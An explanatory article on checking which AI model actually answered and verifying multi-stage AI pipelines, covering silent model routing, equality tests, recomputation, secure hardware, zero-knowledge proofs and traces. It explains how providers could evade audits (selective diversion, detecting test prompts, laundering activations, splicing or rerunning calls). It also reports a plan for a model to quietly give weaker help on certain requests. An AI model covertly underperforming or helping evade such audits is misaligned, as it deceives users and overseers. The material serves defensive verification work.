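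Joint tests can't rule out rare joint failures. If the models never all get the same question wrong in a test of n questions, β could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that β is below one in a million would take about three million graded questions with no joint failure. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. If a rare joint failure would be serious, the operator should assume that A and B can fail together, even if they have never done so in a test.

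## How can a user check which model answered?

Test results for models A, B and C are useful to a user only if those models write the answers, and the name on a service doesn't guarantee this. A router may pick another model, or a safety filter may pass the question to a weaker one. The provider may update or quantize the model and keep the old name, and a reseller may never have had access to the named model. Providers disclose some of these changes and hide others, and a single answer looks much the same whether or not the model has changed.

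### Switching in ChatGPT and Claude

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The Decoder reported that ChatGPT switched models message by message without notifying users, who found out only if they asked it which model was active. Its answer is weak evidence, because an operator can instruct any model to give any name.

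A menu entry can also stand for several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, a user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at four of the five thinking levels and GPT-6 Astra at the fifth. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking when the user reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro.

A service can get worse even when it reports the right model name. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 and restored it 25 days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Developers can't always avoid such changes by pinning a dated version, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name.

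OpenAI is clearer about some of the switches it makes between models for safety reasons. When it launched the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted risky cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the API's request logs show which model responded, though at first only a test version of one program displayed a notice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers users a button to retry with a faster, weaker model and promises that this control won't switch models silently.

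Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a system in which classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. A request flagged for offensive cybersecurity may go to Opus 4.8, and one flagged for biology may go to Opus 5. When a switch happens, the user sees a notice, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. On the API, requests switch models only if the developer has configured a fallback. If the example service used Fable 5 as model C with such a fallback, its operator would have to log which model wrote each answer, because "C" could mean two or three different models.

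A label naming the model doesn't reveal every way a provider might alter its answers. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to visibly redirecting these requests to Opus 4.8.

These notices are all the provider's own statements. Users and auditors have four ways to look for independent evidence:

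| Check | What the checker needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Samples from the service and from a trusted reference | Hundreds of answers, often many more | A small or well-chosen share of diverted questions |
| Recomputation | The weights, the full prompt and data recorded during the answer | One pass through the model per answer | Cheaper models, if it compares only activations |
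| Secure hardware | A signed report that covers the weights | A few percent of speed on a busy machine | Attacks on the chip or by its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the right weights, and a proof for the answer | Often tens of times the computation of the answer | Whatever the proof leaves out, such as sampling |

### Comparing samples

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two distributions of responses, one from the service and one from a reference. The auditor sends both the same prompts, several times each because a model's output is partly random. For an open model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it can be earlier responses from the same API, but this shows only whether the service has changed.

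Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If P is the reference and Q the service, the distance between them is

D = k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q)

where k is the average number of matches between two random answers from the sources in brackets. Suppose the answers are one word long, and the reference replies "yes" 90% of the time and the service 60%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. D is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 1.16 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the two gave the same words equally often.

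Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught a quantized or watermarked model about three times in four. Swaps between different model families were easier to detect. The test caught all of them even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which lowers its power. Under the same conditions, it caught only about three quarters of the swaps between some members of the Llama family.

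In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, each a company's version of one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had released. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings could explain it. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

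Later audits examined resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran the same test on three unofficial resellers, covering eight model configurations. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's versions on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Results from a separate fingerprinting method broadly matched these findings. The paper cautions that a service could pass the test and still be dishonest, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

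Tests can also raise false alarms, because an honest provider may add a system prompt, discourage repetition or use a different temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Each of these changes shifts all the answers together, so *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give at any temperature. It collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints known to be honest. Once the rival tests had to tolerate the same legitimate settings, they had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a different model.

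*AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to call, because text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider of agent services. It detected when one model was fully substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested, but full substitution is easier to detect than partial substitution.

### Why a mixture is harder to detect

If a provider sends a random 5% of questions to another model, the chance that an auditor's sample of 50 contains none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The auditor needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one, but one answer from the other model among 59 hardly changes the averages that an equality test compares.

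The mathematics of the test makes this worse. If a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the two distributions differ by only s times as much, and D depends on the square of that difference:

D(mixture) = s² × D(full substitution)

In the yes-or-no example, diverting 5% of questions lowers the share of "yes" from 90% to 88.5%, and D is 0.00045, compared with 0.18 for full substitution. Because the random error in D shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, the auditor needs about 400 times as many answers to detect this smaller difference. If an audit for full substitution takes 250 answers, one for 5% substitution would take about 100,000, and a $1 audit would become a $400 one. At 20% substitution, the auditor still needs about 25 times as many answers as for full substitution. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, cites Cai, Shi and colleagues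 for the finding that equality tests fail when the provider substitutes 20% of answers or less.

Tests that score each answer separately avoid some of this averaging, but they work only if the substitute's answers are recognisably different. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of the answers came from the substitute, using models from the Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT and MiMo families in a controlled setting.

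All of these calculations assume that the provider diverts questions at random, but a router can divert them selectively. If it diverts only questions longer than 2,000 words, an auditor who sends short Wikipedia prompts will never reach the substitute, however large the sample. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that a router could also detect test questions, especially ones constructed for the test. The auditor's best defence is to use questions that resemble ordinary traffic, but even these look suspicious if the same account sends each one ten times.

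The example service has an honest router, which complicates the audit further. If its operator promises to send hard questions to C and easy ones to B, the auditor needs to know what mixture of answers from B and C to expect, and a reference copy of B alone can't show that. Identifying which model wrote a particular answer requires evidence produced for that answer.

### Recomputing the answer

An auditor who has the weights can run the prompt and the answer through the model again. This takes one pass because the whole answer is already available, so it is much faster than generating the answer word by word. Because of rounding, the numbers won't exactly match those from the original run, so the comparison needs some tolerance.

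In TOPLOC, the provider records the largest values in the model's final hidden layer while the model answers, and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the method detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

A provider might still get around a check based only on activations. It could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the finished text through the advertised model to produce genuine activations. The auditor would see the correct activations for a text that the advertised model didn't write. Song calls this laundering, and it saves money because running the advertised model once over finished text costs less than generating the text with it.

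Checking the random choices makes laundering harder. DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), can use a random seed that the provider and the auditor share. Suppose the advertised model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.60 and "Tuesday" 0.40, and the software picks "Monday" whenever the random number is below 0.60. If the seed gives 0.3, the next word should be "Monday", so "Tuesday" would be evidence of a different model.

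Small changes to a model cause only a few such mismatches. If quantization lowers the probability of "Monday" from 0.60 to 0.58, the choice changes only when the random number falls between those values, or 2% of the time. Similar shifts over 1,000 tokens would cause about 20 mismatches. If ordinary rounding shifts the probabilities by 0.0005, an honest run has about one mismatch in 2,000 tokens, so it is easy to tell apart from a run of the quantized model.

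DiFR can also compare compressed activations. According to Song, it detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, so a randomly chosen quantized run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 99.9% of the time.

The operator of the example service could use these methods to check a company that hosts B, because the operator has B's weights. A ChatGPT user can't use them, because the user has neither the model's weights nor the hidden system prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) makes the same point about many auditing methods and instead relies on the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show. For closed models, recomputation needs an auditor whom the provider trusts with the weights.

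### Attesting the loaded weights

A trusted execution environment can show a user which model it loaded if its signed report covers the weights. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a 2026 survey by the GitHub user dcolley, mentions Tinfoil's Modelwrap, a commercial tool that ties the weights to the report.

The answer must also come from the machine in the report. Otherwise, the operator could show a genuine report for a machine running B and take the answer from another machine running a cheaper model. The program inside the secure environment can prevent this by signing each answer with a key that never leaves that environment, if the report covers the key. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the digest of the weights with the one B's supplier published.

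This method adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. Song cites measurements on an NVIDIA H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. The user has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and ANSSI's doubts about hostile administrators also apply. Song adds that the method requires particular GPUs and doesn't work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

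Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* also presents such hardware as a way to protect model weights and users' data. When a provider builds a system for that purpose, users can't use it to check which model answered unless the provider also gives them the reports and a digest to compare them against.

### Proving the computation

With zero-knowledge proofs, the user does not have to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then attaches a proof to each answer.

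Proving used to be slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small with 16 tokens of text, using 32 processor threads and no GPU. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, reduces the memory needed by proving each layer separately and linking the layers with commitments. Newer systems run on GPUs and handle much larger models. The table also includes Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves only some parts of the computation:

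| System | Model | What it proved | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | One inference | 803 seconds | Yes |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 blocks | 1,259 seconds | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | Random samples from one response | 450 seconds | Intended, but not yet fully proven |

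The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. FlashProve, from Anthropic, covers by far the largest model, though each token uses only 16 billion of its parameters. According to *Sable*, a rival system, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely one after the window. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and neither setting checks random sampling. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stops. It costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. However, each proof reveals some information about the computation, so repeated proofs would eventually leak a closed model's weights.

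FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and with how many requests run together. Sable's integer version has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, a 100-token answer would almost certainly contain a difference. A provider therefore has to serve the integer version to users, or it won't be able to prove its honest answers.

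*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves time by checking only part of the computation. The provider commits to all the activations but reveals only the activations and weights along a path through the network. The user can check these in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for a zkLLM proof of Llama 2 7B. The method suits open models better because it exposes some of the weights.

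Song's design also checks samples, but it works with the floating-point model that the provider actually serves and is meant to keep the weights hidden. It draws 105 samples from each of three pools, or 315 in total. If half of the computation is wrong, each sample has a ½ chance of missing the problem, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The design needs this many because a cheating provider could keep generating proofs until it got a set of samples that missed the problem. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹.

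A provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, or substitute just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time, because both are within the default limits. Song argues that this is acceptable because providers usually save money by sending whole requests to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

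The 450-second result used a lighter version on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. This version used 153 samples, chosen with a random seed from outside the provider, and the whole process took about 100 times as long as writing the response. Song also reports a proof in 1.49 seconds on a 30-billion-parameter model, but it covers a single component, reveals some weights and isn't tied to the answer the user received.

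At these prices, Song suggests that the provider commit to every response and prove a random 1% of them. This brings back part of the sampling problem, because the sample can miss diverted responses. If the provider diverts 5% of 1,000 requests, the chance that none of the 50 diverted responses is selected for proof is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Over 10,000 requests, it falls to 0.7%. As long as the provider commits to its responses before anyone draws the sample, it can't pick out questions that are safe to divert, as it could in a statistical audit.

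A valid proof shows only that the provider ran the model it committed to, so users also need a way to check that commitment. Song describes an attack by Gong, Liu and Li (2026) in which a network has the advertised size, but many of its weights are zero or follow a simple pattern, so running it takes far less work. Its proofs would still be valid. For an open model, anyone can check the commitment by computing it from the published weights. For a closed model, users need an independent evaluator to test the committed model and publish the results with the commitment.

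## How can a chain of model calls be checked from end to end?

An operator can show genuine evidence for every model call it reports and still misrepresent how the service reached its answer. The calls may come from different runs, one may be missing, or the operator may have repeated one until it gave a convenient result. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, therefore require both valid evidence for each call and a consistent transcript that connects the calls. They write about AI agents, in which a language model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results, but a fixed pipeline needs the same two checks.

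### Calls from different runs

Suppose the company in the running example raises parental leave from 10 weeks to 16 on Tuesday morning. An employee asks about it that afternoon, and the operator wants her to see the old figure. The search index returns the new policy, but the operator attaches an answer that model B gave on Monday:

| Stage | Date of the call | Digest of input | Digest of output |
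|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Tuesday | 3c1e… | 71ab… |
| Model B | Monday | f093… | 8d20… |

Both calls took place, and a proof for either one would be valid. The verifier can detect the splice only by comparing the digest of the retrieval stage's output (71ab…) with the digest of B's input (f093…). The evidence for each stage has to cover both its input and output digests, because otherwise the operator could fill in matching digests later.

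Software often reformats one stage's output before passing it on, for instance by inserting the passages into a prompt. Grigor and colleagues put digests of the formatting and parsing programs in a document that describes the agent, so the verifier can repeat this step. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a single-author company paper, Zhou (2026) has the sender and receiver both sign each handover so that a dishonest receiver can't change its recorded input. This helps when different companies run the two stages, but not when one operator holds both keys.

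The operator could also replay Monday's entire run, whose digests all match. To prevent this, the user's software can send a new random number with each question, and every stage can include that number in its signed record as a run identifier. Monday's records would then carry the wrong identifier.

### Missing calls

Suppose the router sends the question to all three answer models. A and C answer "16 weeks" and B answers "10 weeks". If the operator deletes the calls to A and C, the record looks like that of an ordinary run in which the router chose only B.

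The operator can rule this out by committing to a list of calls before making them. In the example service, the list depends on the router, so the router's signed output would have to name the models to call. The verifier would then expect an answer or a signed error message from each named model, and would reject a record with one answer and nothing from the others.

An agent chooses its tool calls as it runs, so nobody can list them all in advance. Developers often use a hash chain instead, a log in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one. The chain exposes later edits but not events that the software never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none and a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

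*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the services an agent calls sign receipts and put them in a public log. Each receipt is hard to forge or alter, but whoever runs the log can withhold some. An agent that uses only services outside the scheme leaves no receipts, so its owner can't tell it apart from an agent that did nothing.

### Repeated calls

Because a model's answers vary, an operator can run a stage many times and keep the answer it likes. If B gives the desired answer 10% of the time, 22 attempts have a 90% chance of producing it at least once. The chosen run is genuine and its digests match.

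Fixing the randomness in advance largely prevents an operator from rerunning a stage until it gets an answer it likes. The operator first commits to a secret number s, and the user then sends a random number r. The seed for stage i is H(s‖r‖i), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the values. Neither side can choose the seed alone, and repeating the stage with the same input gives the same answer apart from small rounding effects. The operator also has to commit to the prompt template, since a slightly different prompt would give a new answer with the same seed. Failed runs have to stay in the record too, or the operator could report a fault and ask for a new random number whenever it disliked an answer.

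Grigor and colleagues' framework doesn't include this protection. They count an output as authentic if some valid run of the agent contains it, so the best of 22 runs would count. They acknowledge that an operator could select outputs or replay old proofs, and suggest timestamps or public sources of randomness to counter replay.

### Stages that nobody can check

Zhou proves that one uncheckable stage in the middle of a chain affects every later stage. If nobody can check the retrieval stage, rerunning model B shows only that B processed the passages it received, which the operator may have invented.

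When a stage's computation can't be checked, the auditor can sometimes check its output instead. In the example service, the auditor could compare the passages with the company's signed documents, though this wouldn't show that the search returned the most relevant ones. Zhou suggests placing a human reviewer, secure hardware or a second run after a stage that can't be checked.

Zhou also recommends using models with repeatable outputs in the middle of a chain. In tests of nine models, the average match between repeated answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A stage that uses Kimi K2.5 is therefore much harder to check by rerunning than one that uses Claude Haiku 4.5.

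### Alimoğlu's protocol

Alimoğlu's preprint of September 2026 describes a way to check stages whose outputs vary. It uses a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can rewrite, and works as follows:

1. When a stage starts, the operator's software hashes its input and the rules for checking it. The rules name a distance measure, the largest distance allowed, the software environment and how long the operator must keep the files.
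2. When the stage finishes, the software hashes its output and its context. The context includes anything else the stage depended on, such as a random seed, the model version or a tool's response.
3. The operator publishes these digests on the ledger, with an identifier for the stage and a link to the operator's previous entry.
4. Anyone who doubts the output can request the input, output, context and rules, and compare them with the digests.
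5. The challenger reruns the stage k times with the recorded input and context, measures the distance from the recorded output to each new one, and accepts if the median is within the limit τ.

In symbols, the challenger accepts output y if

median(d(y, y′₁), …, d(y, y′ₖ)) ≤ τ

where y′₁ to y′ₖ are the new outputs and d is the distance. The median prevents one unusual rerun from deciding the result. If the operator doesn't supply one of the files, the protocol marks the stage as unavailable, though the challenger can't tell refusal from a network fault.

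The ledger accepts only one entry per operator for each stage identifier, which combines the run's name, the stage's position and the digest of its input. This prevents some selective reruns, but the operator chooses that name and could register the same run under two names. The ledger also receives the rules together with the output's digest, so it can't show that the operator chose the rules first. Alimoğlu notes that closing these gaps would require a signature from whoever requested the run.

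### What the experiments found

Alimoğlu tested the protocol on a synthetic pipeline with three stages. A language model answered questions from the public test set HotpotQA, an embedding model ranked ten paragraphs for each question, and a website supplied a random number. The accuracy tests covered only the language model's answers. The distance between two answers was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it was small when the answers were about the same thing.

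The model answered 30 questions three times each. Alimoğlu used half of the questions to set the limit at 0.608 and the other half to test it. The limit accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

A real attacker would be unlikely to submit an answer to the wrong question. When Alimoğlu had a model write confident but false answers to the right question, the protocol accepted 27 of 29. One false answer reversed the order of two American Civil War battles and gave wrong dates, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. The distance was small because embedding distance mostly measures whether texts are about the same topic, and both answers were about the same battles.

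### Why more reruns don't help

The protocol caught three of the 29 false answers with one rerun and two with five. More reruns give a better estimate of the typical distance, but they don't change that distance. The false answers had a median distance of 0.240, far below the limit, so they usually still pass when the estimate is better.

Suppose each rerun has a 10% chance of differing from a false answer by more than the limit of 0.608. A check against one rerun then detects the false answer 10% of the time. A check against the median of five reruns detects it only 0.9% of the time, because at least three of them must differ by that much. If the chance for each rerun were 70%, using five would raise detection from 70% to 84%. Extra reruns therefore help only when each one is more likely than not to exceed the limit.

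A lower limit would catch more false answers, but one fixed limit has to accommodate the stage's most variable honest answers. Alimoğlu therefore tried setting a separate limit for each execution. The challenger measures the distance between every pair of reruns and uses

limit = μ + σ

where μ is the mean of those distances and σ is their standard deviation. If the reruns are typically 0.09 apart with a standard deviation of 0.03, the limit is 0.12, and an answer at a distance of 0.24 fails.

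These are the results with five reruns:

| Recorded output | Correct decisions with the fixed limit | Correct decisions with separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Answer to another question | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the same question | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| False answer designed to pass the fixed limit | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer designed to pass the separate limits | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

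Part of the improvement comes from having a stricter limit. The best fixed limit that still accepted all 15 honest answers was 0.437, and it caught nine of the 29 false answers. Separate limits caught 19. They are also harder for an attacker to target, because the challenger's reruns take place after the operator has committed to an answer. But an attacker can choose when to cheat, and detection fell to 6 of 10 when Alimoğlu left out five cases in which the attacker could foresee failure.

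Setting separate limits requires enough reruns to estimate how much honest answers vary. The method wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest answers with three reruns and none with five. It still accepted some false answers, including the one about the battles. Alimoğlu applied the method to data from the experiments but hasn't yet added it to the rules that operators commit to.

Zhou's version, which also reruns stages, has a similar problem with prose. It can accept a match score as low as 0.10, but answers from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average. A typical answer from the wrong model could therefore pass, although Zhou describes 0.114 as well below the limit. Zhou also proposes flagging any answer that fails at least one of four measures, which should catch more wrong-model answers.

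### How errors add up

A low error rate for each stage can become a high one for the chain. One wrong rejection among Alimoğlu's 45 honest pairs is a rate of 2.2%. If ten stages each have this rate and err independently, the chance that an honest run fails at least one check is

1 − 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

so the verifier would reject about a fifth of honest runs. If the errors always occurred in the same runs, the figure would be only 2.2%. If they never did, it would be 22%. Stages that always give exactly the same output shouldn't add any errors, so the calculation needs to count only the variable ones.

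The 2.2% is uncertain because the 45 pairs came from only 15 questions. One of the 15 produced an error, a rate of 6.7% (95% interval 1.2% to 29.8%). At 6.7% per stage, the verifier would reject half of all honest ten-stage runs. Across the interval, that share ranges from 11% to 97%. The full procedure with five reruns rejected none of 15 honest answers, but that sample is too small to rule out a false rejection rate of several percent.

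To keep wrong rejections at 2.2% for the whole chain, each stage's rate would have to be about 0.22%. Reaching that rate with the same distance measure requires a looser limit, which lets more false answers through. An attacker needs to alter only one stage, so adding unaltered stages doesn't make the alteration easier to catch.

Small changes can also accumulate without failing any check. Suppose ten stages each copy a price, and the verifier allows a difference of 5% at each stage. An operator who adds 5% every time ends up with a price 63% too high (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Every stage passes because the verifier reruns it from the previous stage's altered output. Rerunning the whole chain from the original question could reveal the change, but honest differences can also grow from stage to stage, so this comparison may need a looser limit. The check should require an exact match for anything that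 a stage only copies.

### Cryptographic proofs of a whole run

Cryptographic proofs avoid these tolerances because they show that a particular computation took place. Balan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found no implementation that covered everything from the training data to the final answer. They advise against covering all of this with one proof, because the provider would have to prove the training again for every answer, and a method that works well for training may be inefficient for answering questions.

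Balan and colleagues propose linking separate proofs instead. The software for each step checks the commitments from the previous step, runs its computation, commits to the new outputs, and then proves that it did so correctly. The steps may be hard to link if the training proof and the answering proof use differently rounded versions of the same model. Balan and colleagues cite one system, ZKAUDIT, that can link these two proofs directly.

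By 2026, researchers could prove that an entire agent run was computed correctly, but the proof did not cover the model's training. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) uses the fact that each token in a language model's text depends only on the tokens before it. Running the model once over the finished transcript therefore repeats the computation for every step, so one proof can cover them all. This proof incorporates separate proofs for the tools, some showing that a response came from a particular website over an encrypted connection and others that a program ran correctly.

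Wang and colleagues took about three and a half minutes to prove a 512-token transcript from GPT-2, or 0.40 seconds per token. This was 767 times faster than an earlier system, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. They also proved a run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and the verifier checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) produces a proof at each turn instead. Each proof commits to the state after the previous turn, so the last proof covers the whole conversation and rules out splicing between turns. The language model runs on an outside service, and the proof shows only which response that service sent. Zhou points out that the agent's identity covers its program but not tools it adds later, so an agent could gain abilities without changing its identity.

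For the retrieval stage, operators can also use *V3DB* (2026) to commit to a snapshot of a search index and later prove that a search ran correctly on it. The proofs take milliseconds to check, and the prototype produces them up to 22 times faster than a simpler design. In the parental leave example, the operator would also have to show that the snapshot was Tuesday's and that the index matched the embedding model.

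A proof of a whole run doesn't show that the answer is true, because a model can correctly compute a false answer (*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, 2026). A passage's presence in the transcript also doesn't show that it influenced the answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) makes this distinction between cited and influential sources.

### Chained hardware reports

Secure hardware is a faster way to connect stages. Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment that checks the previous stage's signature before accepting its output. The environment then signs the current stage's output together with the run identifier and the digest of the stage's input.

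The operator can also run the service's coordinating program in a secure environment. If that program contains the list of calls and the method for choosing seeds, the hardware's report covers both the calls and how the service combines them. The operator then couldn't drop A's vote without changing the program's digest. But the operator still controls the machine and could restart the run before the user sees the answer, so the user needs to choose the run identifier and track unanswered requests.

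Hardware reports don't replace the other records. Zhou notes that an agent in a secure environment can still pick up new tools if nobody checks its list of permitted tools.

The chain is also only as secure as its least secure component. Grigor and colleagues prove that combined evidence resists the attackers that every component's evidence can resist. If the answer model relies on secure hardware and a price feed relies on an outside witness, someone who can defeat either the hardware or the witness may be able to forge a run.

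### Closed models and live tools

If model C runs behind another company's API, the operator can't rerun it on its own machines or prove its computation. Grigor and colleagues offer two ways to show at least what the company's server sent:

| | Secure relay | Notarised connection |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Secure hardware forwards the request and signs the exchange | An outside notary takes part in the encrypted connection and signs a commitment to the exchange |
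| Who can read the exchange | The program inside the secure hardware | Only the operator and the server |
| Direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.80 seconds | 1.97 seconds | 2.46 seconds for the first message, 6.61 for the 32nd |
| Whom the verifier has to trust | The hardware and the server | The notary and the server |

A notarised connection lets the operator reveal the relevant parts of the exchange and hide secrets such as the API key. It also slows the exchange, increasingly so as a conversation goes on, because each request contains all the earlier messages. Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically less than threefold, but by the 32nd message it was more than threefold for four of the five models they tested, and nearly eightfold for the fastest model.

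A cryptocurrency trading agent combined both methods. A secure relay fetched public market data, and a notarised connection carried the requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average with notarised requests, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the requests.

Neither method shows which model ran on the company's server. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as described, so a company that secretly replaced C with a cheaper model would still pass the check. Users need separate evidence of which model handled that call.

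Live data poses a different problem because a price or weather report may have changed by the time someone reruns the stage. Alimoğlu's protocol records the original response and reuses it in the rerun. This shows whether the output fits the recorded response, but the operator could have invented that response. A notarised connection would rule this out, though the website could still be wrong. The operator could also request a price ten times and keep the most useful one, so the record also needs a fixed time and number of requests.

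Grigor and colleagues' framework covers a single model that calls tools one after another. Grigor and colleagues leave parallel arrangements, such as a vote among models A, B and C, to future work.

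## Which component caused a wrong result?

An operator with a complete and accurate record of a run still has to work out why the answer was wrong. It helps to ask separately which components ran, which one made the first error, and which change would have prevented the wrong answer.

Suppose the parental leave policy from the earlier example changes on 10 June instead, and an employee asks about it on 15 June. The search index dates from 1 June, so it doesn't contain the new policy. The search returns a May newsletter, which says that leave will rise from 10 weeks to 16 in June. The router sends the question to models A and C. A misreads the newsletter and answers "10 weeks", C answers "16 weeks", and the judge picks A's answer.

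| Stage | What happened | Would correcting only this stage have given the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Returned the newsletter, not the new policy | Probably, because A would have had a clearer text |
| Model A | Misread the newsletter | Yes, because both answers would have said 16 weeks |
| Model C | Answered correctly | Nothing to correct |
| Judge | Picked A's answer | Yes, because C's answer was right |

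Model B didn't run, so the operator can rule it out. The search made the first error, but any of three changes would have prevented the wrong answer. Rebuilding the index is probably the easiest, but a better judge might also catch other mistakes.

### What a trace should contain

A trace is the record of one request as it passes through a system. Cesarano and Monperrus want operators to tag every response with the versions of the model, prompt template, index and filter that produced it, along with the decoding settings, such as the temperature. A trace of the employee's question could look like this:

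| Step | Reads from | Component and version | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Embedding model 1.0, 5a6b… | |
| 2 | Step 1 | Search index of 1 June, c77d… | Five passages |
| 3 | The question | Router 3.0, 41c0… | |
| 4 | Steps 2 and 3 | Model A 1.0, 9be2… | Answer prompt 7, temperature 0.2 |
| 5 | Steps 2 and 3 | Model C 5.0, d318… | Answer prompt 7, temperature 0.2 |
| 6 | Steps 4 and 5 | Judge 1.2, 6e90… | Judge prompt 3, temperature 0 |
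| 7 | Step 6 | Address filter, rule set 12 | |

The date in step 2 is a clue, because it shows that the index is older than the new policy. The "Reads from" column lets the operator trace an error back through the steps. Monitoring tools such as OpenTelemetry can link each step to the step that started it, but the operator also needs to know every output that a step read. The judge, for example, read two. The trace should also name the software that runs the models, because that software can affect the answers.

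Versions alone don't show what A misread, so the trace also needs each component's full input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems of AI agents, had experts label the faulty step in each run, and then asked language models to find it:

| What the trace contained | Right component | Right step |
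|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Losing the inputs made failures harder to trace than losing the description did, and finding the exact step was affected most. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in an older dataset that recorded only outputs. They concluded that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of these failures.

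### Three changes in a fortnight

Cesarano and Monperrus use a hypothetical case to explain what they call the observability gap. A service that answers questions from documents starts giving worse answers. Within the same two weeks, its operator updated the embedding model and rebuilt the index, tightened a filter, and edited the system prompt. If nobody recorded which versions produced each answer, the operator has little evidence of which change caused the decline.

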